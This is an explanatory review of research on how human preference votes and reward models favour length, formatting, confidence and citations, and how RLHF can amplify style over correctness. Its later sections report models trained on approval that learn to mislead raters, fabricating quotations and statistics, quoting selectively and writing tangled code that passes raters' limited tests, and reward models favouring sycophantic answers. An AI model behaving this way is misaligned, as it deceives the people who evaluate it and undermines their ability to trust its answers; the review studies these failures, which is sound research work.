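People can compare two answers without deciding whether either one is true. They may vote for the clearer answer, the longer one or the one with more links, and a developer who trains a model on the votes will reward all of these qualities together. Researchers study what wins votes by relating the votes to features of the answers. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a longer or more heavily cited answer usually differs from its rival in other ways too.

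### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false claim, a contradiction or a refusal to answer. Refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less, so the score was a weak guide to whether a text was accurate.

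The researchers then gave the models instructions about style, which the crowdworkers could not see; they saw only the finished texts. In one pair of instructions, the model had to answer either assertively, as if it knew the subject very well, or with caution and uncertainty. In the other, it had to use either technical terms and long words or language suited to a child. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

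Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones, so they gave confident wording more credit for accuracy than it deserved. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in complex texts, but the crowdworkers' reports hardly varied with complexity, so they gave technical wording less credit for accuracy than it deserved.

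Texts that people rated as more assertive or more complex also got higher overall scores (correlations of 0.68 and 0.53). These correlations don't show which rating influenced the other, since a reader may call a text assertive because it is good. The models are old, and the people who counted the errors also designed the experiment, so their counts are not fully independent.

### What do more recent votes reward?

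In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its judgements with the votes. Their measure, strength, is 0 when a trait has no relation to the votes and 1 when the answer with more of it always wins. If the two answers differed in a trait every time, a strength of 0.17 would mean the answer with more of it won 58.5% of the votes.

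| The answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| gives more examples | 0.10 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

Formatting and length were more strongly linked to votes than factual correctness was, and confidence was linked about as strongly as correctness. But an AI model judged which answer was more correct, and any errors it missed could make correctness look less important to voters than it was. The figures also do not measure separate effects, because the traits overlap. A long answer, for instance, usually has room for more examples and structure.

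Expertise seems to weaken these preferences without removing them. Findeis and colleagues also studied a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts voted on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert votes, and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes. For structured formatting, the strength was 0.22 and 0.23 among experts, and 0.25 and 0.26 among non-experts. Both groups judged the same answers, so differences between the answers can't explain the gap.

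Developers can see which styles do well. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena that differed from the version it released to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two and found that the arena version was more verbose and enthusiastic, and used more bold and italic text, in nearly every pair of answers. They did not investigate why the versions differed.

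Voters may not realise how much such features affect them. Using data from late 2023, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI with how they rated 29,347 answers. Participants first rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89. They then asked questions and rated answers from up to four models to the same question, from 1 to 100.

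Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Compared with other answers to the same question, and after allowing for which model wrote it, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the question added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusal language took away 2.1. These effects are modest, since the best-rated and worst-rated answers to a question were typically 52 points apart.

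People also thought longer answers were more factual and informative. Length predicted this impression better than the density of numbers and names did. Chen and colleagues did not check the answers' accuracy, so the impression may have been right. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and a few more sentences could easily add useful facts to an answer that short.

Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities of answers using simple features of the text, such as numbers and names to represent factuality. With these measures, they found no reliable relation on average between the qualities people said they valued and the ratings they gave. But people who valued a quality highly did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong in it. People's stated values therefore seem to match what readers perceive in an answer, and those perceptions may be mistaken.

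Part of the preference for length is probably taste. People whose written feedback in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings than people who asked for longer ones.

### Do voters check what a citation supports?

Citations provide the clearest test of a credential cue. A reader can see at a glance that an answer cites a source, but checking whether the source supports the claim takes work.

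Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. People asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. To estimate what a feature adds to an answer's chances, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a score for its general strength:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + cd))

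Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems, c is the coefficient for a given feature, and d is the normalised difference between the two systems' answers in that feature. If the systems are equally strong and their answers do not differ in the feature, A wins 50% of the time. If c is 0.27, raising d from 0 to 1 increases this to about 57%.

For about 800 conversations, an AI model read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Irrelevant citations were associated with about as many extra votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

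This fits the idea that voters notice citations without checking them, but there are other explanations. Many irrelevant citations concerned a related topic, or accompanied a claim that went slightly beyond the source, so a voter would have had to read the cited page to notice the mismatch. Systems that cite more may also do more research. One system won 64% of its comparisons when set to use more search results, which also produced more citations, and 58% when set to use fewer.

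Answers that linked to technology sites, blogs and social media tended to get slightly more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia fewer, even after the researchers controlled for the number of citations. Voters therefore did not simply favour official-looking sources. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern when researchers voted on answers to questions about scientific literature. Supporting citations helped an answer about as much as citations that did not support the claim hurt it.

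| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Users of a public website | 102 researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications each |
| Training | None required | One hour |
| Questions | Any topic, about a fifth of them simple factual lookups | Scientific literature |
| Format of answers | Chosen by each system | Plain text |
| Sources available | Each system ran its own search | Both models received the same passages |
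| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers are probably better than laypeople at recognising when a paper doesn't support a claim, but the table shows several other differences that could have produced the same result, so we can't conclude that only experts check citations. SciArena's voters had agreed to evaluate scientific answers and had received training. Its questions were about published research, so a wrong citation damaged the main content of the answer. Plain text removed some of the formatting that might have influenced votes, and both models worked from the same passages, so extra citations could not reflect a better search.

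The categories also differ, since SciArena counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together. If its voters had penalized only the contradicting ones, the combined coefficient could still have been negative. The studies also used different AI models for the labelling. A fairer test would have laypeople and researchers vote on the same cited answers, on the same website and with the same instructions.

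Even researchers do not always prefer answers with more citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety, which is higher when an answer spreads its citations evenly over more sources. An answer that cites one paper four times has no variety, while one that cites four papers once each scores 2. Citing each of those four papers twice doubles the number of citations but leaves the score at 2.

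Hou and colleagues found that an answer's chance of winning was 1.8 points higher with one standard deviation more variety in its sources, and 3.5 points lower with one standard deviation more citations. Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive effect of the number of citations in data from the same platform. The two results are compatible if the extra citations in the newer analysis mostly repeat the same sources, since that analysis held variety, length and content constant.

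In a second dataset, 31 annotators with PhD-level training judged answers to research questions. The 169 usable comparisons gave larger but less certain estimates of 11.7 points in favour of variety and 6.5 points against more citations. Annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the numbered citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a mismatch that a layperson could also spot. Annotators in both datasets could open the sources, but the votes don't show how often they did.

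### Random citations and trust

Unlike these studies, which used whatever citations the answers already had, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) assigned citations at random. In the experiment, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. The citations led either to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer or to pages taken from other people's questions.

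Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so having a citation seems to have mattered more than how many there were. After adjusting for demographic differences, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Using random citations instead cut that gain by 0.27, leaving trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations, which could be due to chance.

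The penalty for random citations is also hard to interpret. The answers showed citations only as numbers, and people had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Readers who never looked could not tell that a citation was random, and so few checks can hardly explain a drop of 0.27 points across the whole group. Part of the drop may come from chance differences between the people in each group, especially as the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

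People who looked at a random citation rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for an answer without citations. Checking may therefore remove the benefit of an irrelevant citation, but few people checked. The experiment measured trust in single answers, not votes between two, and did not establish whether the answers were correct.

### How much of each answer do raters read?

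Raters often decide before they have read both answers in full. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. People had to move the mouse over blurred words to reveal them, so the researchers could follow what they read.

People skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end, particularly in rejected answers. They went back to the chosen answer in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Among people who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last, which looks like a final check on a decision they had mostly made.

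Raters who reread tended to agree with other raters more often, while those who went back and forth between the two answers tended to agree less. Going back and forth probably reflects a close decision more than careless reading. Raters who skipped more words did not agree less. The researchers had no independent measure of which answer was better, so higher agreement may not mean better judgment.

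If raters read technical answers in the same way, the opening will strongly influence their votes. But most of the questions in this study were everyday ones, such as how to flavour beef patties, and participants had to uncover the text with a mouse, which slows reading. Raters may read medical or mathematical answers more carefully, or give up on them sooner.

### Taste, inference or mistake?

Suppose a rater prefers an answer with headings, confident wording and six citations. They may find it easier to use, which is a legitimate preference. They may have learned that such answers are usually better, which is a fair inference if true. Or they may wrongly take its style as a sign of accuracy when the two are unrelated. All three reasons produce the same vote, and a reward model trained on that vote can amplify the preference whatever its cause.

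To separate taste from beliefs about accuracy, researchers can change an answer's style but not its content, then ask raters which version is more accurate. Taste alone should affect which version raters prefer, but not which they think is more accurate. This works only if people can keep the two judgements apart, and they may not. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers to a different question, the crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question. In a stricter test, researchers would tell raters, truthfully, that both versions are correct, so that any remaining preference for one style is a matter of taste.

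Researchers can't tell whether raters are right to treat a style as a sign of accuracy by changing the style alone, because raters will think the styled version is more accurate either way. Researchers also need to know how often the style accompanies correct answers in the model's ordinary output.

| Explanation | Effect of style alone on judged accuracy | Link between style and correctness in ordinary answers |
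|---|---|---|
| Taste | None | May or may not exist |
| Fair inference | Raises it | About as strong as raters assume |
| Mistake | Raises it | Absent, or weaker than raters assume |

Hosking and colleagues come closest to having both kinds of evidence. Raters thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, but they contained fewer, so raters were wrong to rely on tone there. Raters could have drawn a fair inference from complex language, but they did not. However, this was not a clean test, because the hidden instructions changed the content of the texts as well as their style.

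The arena studies can't distinguish between the three explanations because they have no answer key. A voter in Search Arena who favoured an answer with irrelevant citations may have assumed the sources supported it, reasoned that a system that cites more has probably searched more thoroughly, or wanted links for further reading. Ding and colleagues controlled the citations, but they didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't say whether the extra trust was justified.

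Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary an answer's qualities separately from features such as length, and have independent judges assess those qualities. If the qualities included correctness, as determined by an answer key, the experiment could show how much accuracy raters would give up for a style they like. Researchers would still have to repeat the comparison with ordinary answers for each new model, because the link between style and correctness can change.

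## How can a small preference for style grow during training?

Raters who only slightly favour an expert style, say by 54 votes to 46, can produce a model that uses it almost all the time. This is because training pushes the model towards the answers that score highest, rather than towards matching the raters' split.

### From votes to rewards

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula that Miroyan and colleagues used to compare AI systems. The reward r of each answer takes the place of a system's strength, so the chance that a rater picks A over B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

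P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the votes that raters cast. The formula also works backwards, from votes to rewards, because the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing (the log-odds).

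To see how style competes with correctness, suppose that reward has only two parts:

reward = c × correct + s × style

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is its weight. "Style" is 1 for an answer in an expert style and 0 for a plain one, and s is its weight. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, their votes don't depend on correctness, so c is close to zero however much they care about correctness.

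The two-part version is a simplification, because a real reward model computes one number from the whole text, and the effect of one feature can depend on others. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that features such as length and refusals had weak effects alone but that their interactions mattered.

### From rewards to a trained model

Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that pursues reward without limit can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the best possible outcome of such training:

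new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers differ only in style, training multiplies the odds of the styled one by e^(s/β), so a given advantage grows more when β is smaller.

We can take an illustrative value of s from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). In a sample of data used to train reward models, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The odds are 0.544/0.456 = 1.19, so s, the log-odds, is 0.18. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used a β of 0.1 in one of their experiments. With that value, training multiplies the odds of the jargon version by about 5.8. The table assumes that the starting model used jargon in half of its answers.

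| β | Odds of jargon multiplied by | Share of answers with jargon after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 54.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 85% |
| 0.02 | about 6,800 | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, the model ends up with the same split as the votes. Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in an experiment.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The 54.4% is not adjusted for other features, so the answers with jargon may have won because they were more detailed or more accurate. The value of β is assumed, and its influence depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Real training also stops short of the theoretical best outcome.

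### When does style displace correctness?

A right answer in an expert style earns both rewards. If the model can add the style to right answers as easily as to wrong ones, rewarding the style doesn't favor wrong answers. The two rewards conflict when the model's right answers tend to be plain and its wrong ones tend to sound expert, as in the pair of answers about the virus test. A wrong answer in an expert style scores higher than a plain right one whenever s is larger than c.

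In the next example, the starting model's answers have this pattern, and raters can barely judge correctness. They pick a right answer over an equally styled wrong one 52% of the time, so c is 0.08. The weight on style is still 0.18, and β is 0.1. The starting percentages are invented.

| Answer | Before training | Odds factor, e^(reward/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 55% | 2.2 | 33% |
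| Right, expert style | 5% | 13.0 | 17% |
| Wrong, plain | 10% | 1 | 3% |
| Wrong, expert style | 30% | 5.8 | 47% |

The share of right answers falls from 60% to 50%, even though the raters favour right answers and the average reward goes up. If the raters picked the right answer 60% of the time instead of 52%, training would raise the share of right answers to 96%.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' preference for a confident tone can conflict with correctness. They tested five reward models on questions with known answers and measured how often each one scored the right answer above a wrong one. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer, this accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

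Even when correctness carries more weight than style, style can change first. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the effect of training on a feature depends on how much the starting model already varies in it. If a share p of the model's answers have the feature, the change under light training is roughly

change in share ≈ p × (1 − p) × difference in average reward ÷ β

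Suppose a model uses jargon in half of its answers but gets a hard question right only once in 1,000 attempts. If p is the share of answers with a given trait, then p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for jargon and 0.001 for correctness. For the same difference in reward, the share of answers with jargon would at first grow 250 times as fast as the share of correct answers.

Longer training does not necessarily close the gap. Suppose raters prefer right answers 60% of the time and jargon 54.4% of the time, β is 0.1, and jargon is unrelated to whether an answer is right. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 58 and the odds of jargon by about 6. Yet a model that starts out right 0.1% of the time ends up right only 5.5% of the time, while its use of jargon rises from 50% to 85%.

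In practice the disadvantage is larger, because training can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues had their model write four answers to each request. An answer the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would appear in about 0.4% of these sets of four, while a style it uses half the time would appear in most of them.

### Does this happen in real training?

Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a preference for formatting and followed it through training. They first removed every example with lists from a set of comparisons. A reward model trained on the rest preferred an answer with a list to the same answer without one 51% of the time. They then added pairs of this kind in which the answer with the list won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model preferred the list 77.5% of the time. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference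 for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues used several of these reward models to train language models with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After training, the language models wrote more lists and bold text, even with the reward model that had received no planted examples, perhaps because it still slightly favoured bold. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed set of comparisons. They attribute the increase to format being easier to change than content is to improve.

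Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test whether the difference in reward predicts if a feature becomes more or less common. For each question in which a user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Formatting and flattery are not expert style, but the same mathematics applies to any feature that earns reward.

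### Do reward models copy the raters' taste?

A reward model can give a feature more weight than people do. To measure this, Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they chose 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

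In one example of jargon, the plain version was that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version was that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were online workers from the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI rating work, and they earned about $15 an hour. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because many of the questions needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

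People chose the jargon version 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time, and the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. Reward models also scored vague answers higher about 61% of the time. The closest match was on structure, where the reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. Across all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the majority of people's on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this difference is noise, since the three people who judged a pair often disagreed with one another.

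Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On the whole, people slightly disliked these features, while the reward model tended to give higher scores to responses that had them.

Part of the bias therefore comes from the reward model rather than the rater. One likely reason is that a vote records which answer won but not why. In the sample of 2,500 training examples that gave the 54.4% figure for jargon, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time. Those answers also differed in many other ways, so a reward model can learn to favor jargon or lists when better content was the reason an answer won. However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones whose preferences trained the reward models, so differences between the two groups could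 explain some of the gap.

These results also weaken the worked example about jargon. The reward models gave the jargon version the higher score slightly less than half the time, so jargon had no general advantage for training to amplify. The rewriting replaced plain words with technical ones, and Cruz and Lombrozo found that doing this makes a complete explanation less satisfying. Jargon that fills a gap in a weak explanation might do better, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test that separately.

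A reward model can also inherit bias from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models. Replacing the raters would therefore not remove every bias, although the study was about values and does not show that a preference for expert style has the same origin.

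### Length and overcorrection

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface cue in reward models. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the longer answer had won in 58% of their test pairs, which came from data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. A reward model that scored answers only by length would therefore predict 58% of the votes. The researchers also found that reward rises steeply with length for short answers and then levels off, so subtracting a fixed amount per word corrects some answers too much and others too little.

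Fein and colleagues checked whether length still misleads reward models when the right answer is known. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong solution with a right one of similar length, about 180 words, and with a padded right one of about 480 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but it often picked the right solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, and the models were now more likely to score a short wrong solution above a long right one.

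### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered examples to break the link between a feature and winning. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They kept that answer labelled as the loser and trained the reward model further on the new pairs, usually about 1,000 per feature.

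Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
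| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The results for length, sycophancy and structure could all be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the method overcorrected for sycophancy and structure, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. When they corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models chose jargon just over 23% of the time, close to people's 20.9%. They tested only the reward models, so the study does not show how a language model would write after training with a corrected one.

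### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a corrected reward and found that removing the benefit of one feature can make the model rely more on another, which they call reward bias substitution. They used a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from its score for every word fragment in the answer. They tried no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, repeating each run four times.

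| | Before training | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Right answers, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With the strong penalty, the model also became more confident and got far fewer trivia questions right. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so RLHF alone did not cause these changes in this experiment. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have seen no problem.

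Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already gets lower scores from reward models. They did not test this explanation directly. The estimate for trivia is also imprecise (confidence interval 29% to 52%), and the experiment used only one language model and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases and concluded that none had measured enough to tell whether a bias was gone or another had replaced it. Developers often test a correction on a fixed collection of answers, but the trained model then writes different ones. When the researchers retested one published method, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. Among answers to the same question, which compete during training, the average strength rose slightly, from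 0.10 to 0.12.

They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring accuracy and features that the correction did not target. They did not try this with jargon or credentials. If the same substitution happened with those features, a developer who penalised jargon might get a model that adds more citations or sounds more certain. A developer who only counted technical terms would then conclude that the penalty had worked.

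## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The first direct test suggests that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge answers from before and after the training. People approved more of the wrong answers after training, though the models were right about as often as before. A later re-analysis found that training on one of the two tasks gave the model little chance to learn the right answers, which limits what the result can show.

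### How the test worked

On the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, one of them correct, and had to choose one and argue for it. On the programming task, it had to write a Python program that solved a problem. The models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder with about 7 billion parameters each. They first learned to imitate example arguments and programs, then went through RLHF.

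For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate training runs. The general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and the task-specific one on people's verdicts on the same kind of answers and arguments. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

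That rule imitated the raters, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in the pilot study. Its correlation with the raters' later verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts, so passing the easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped the weakest after a trial round, including some who agreed blindly with the model. The 35 reading raters and ten programming raters who remained were probably less deferential than a typical group. Reading raters had three minutes per answer. Programming raters had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Raters didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody saw the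 same question twice.

### What changed after training

Raters gave their confidence that an answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | almost no gain | almost no gain | almost no gain |
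| Evaluation error (wrong verdicts) | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Training can change which questions a model gets wrong. If it mostly fixed obvious mistakes, the false positive rate would rise even without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 per task. On the reading task, both versions chose the same wrong option for these questions, so only their arguments differed.

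If correctness stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the extra approval in the table went to wrong answers. A wrong verdict either approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one, so the number of extra wrong answers approved is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in wrong verdicts. For every 100 answers, that gives about 8 more wrong answers approved with the general reward, 11 with the task-specific reward and 14 in programming. Approvals of right answers rose by 1, fell by 5 and stayed the same, respectively.

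The samples were small. The two reading columns start from the same model, but its false positive rate is 46.7% in one and 41.0% in the other, presumably because they cover different questions. Still, error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. There were only ten programming raters, though, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant.

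Raters didn't put in less effort either. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. They were also paid for accuracy, earning $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

### What did the models learn to do?

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented after training fitted its argument better. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with a quotation that named researchers and gave figures for the benefit to national economies. Wen and colleagues classed this evidence as fabricated. One rater agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

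The trained model also selectively quoted real fragments of the passage and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Raters had easily noticed when the starting model contradicted itself, but the trained model stuck to one side of the argument.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, but they were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

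Of all these changes, only the quotations and statistics are clear signs of expertise. A consistent argument is easier to follow, but it doesn't suggest that a specialist wrote it. The programs got past limited checking in another way. Raters seem to have given up on reading the tangled code and relied on their tests, which the programs passed. Those passes were real but insufficient evidence. Nothing indicates that raters took the tangled code for skill.

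Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect such answers. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the original rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded correctness instead. A reading answer had to choose the correct option, and a program had to pass every test. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions used for each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards.

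This control run suggests that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing because the reward favours convincing answers, not because of RLHF itself. The reading result is less reassuring than it looks, because the reward ignored the argument. The arguments therefore stayed unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

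### Could the reading model have learned the right answers?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that the model trained to answer questions about passages had usually received only the opening of each one. It was given fewer than 500 tokens, while the full passages averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages left out information needed to answer the question.

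The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't compare it with the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Wen and colleagues said that these limits were deliberate, because people who evaluate answers have limited information too. That is a fair defence of the reward model's limits, since a hurried rater can't read everything, but a weaker defence of withholding the passage from the model that had to answer. A developer who wants right answers has no reason to withhold it.

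Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward. They used the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

They also tried the newer model and the new instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why accuracy didn't improve in the original run, and the older model or its instructions may explain why it fell slightly. The control run did raise correctness, so if it used the same shortened passages, some learning was still possible with them.

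In their re-analysis, Chandna and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the new answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have learned to defend its remaining mistakes more convincingly. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They did find that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

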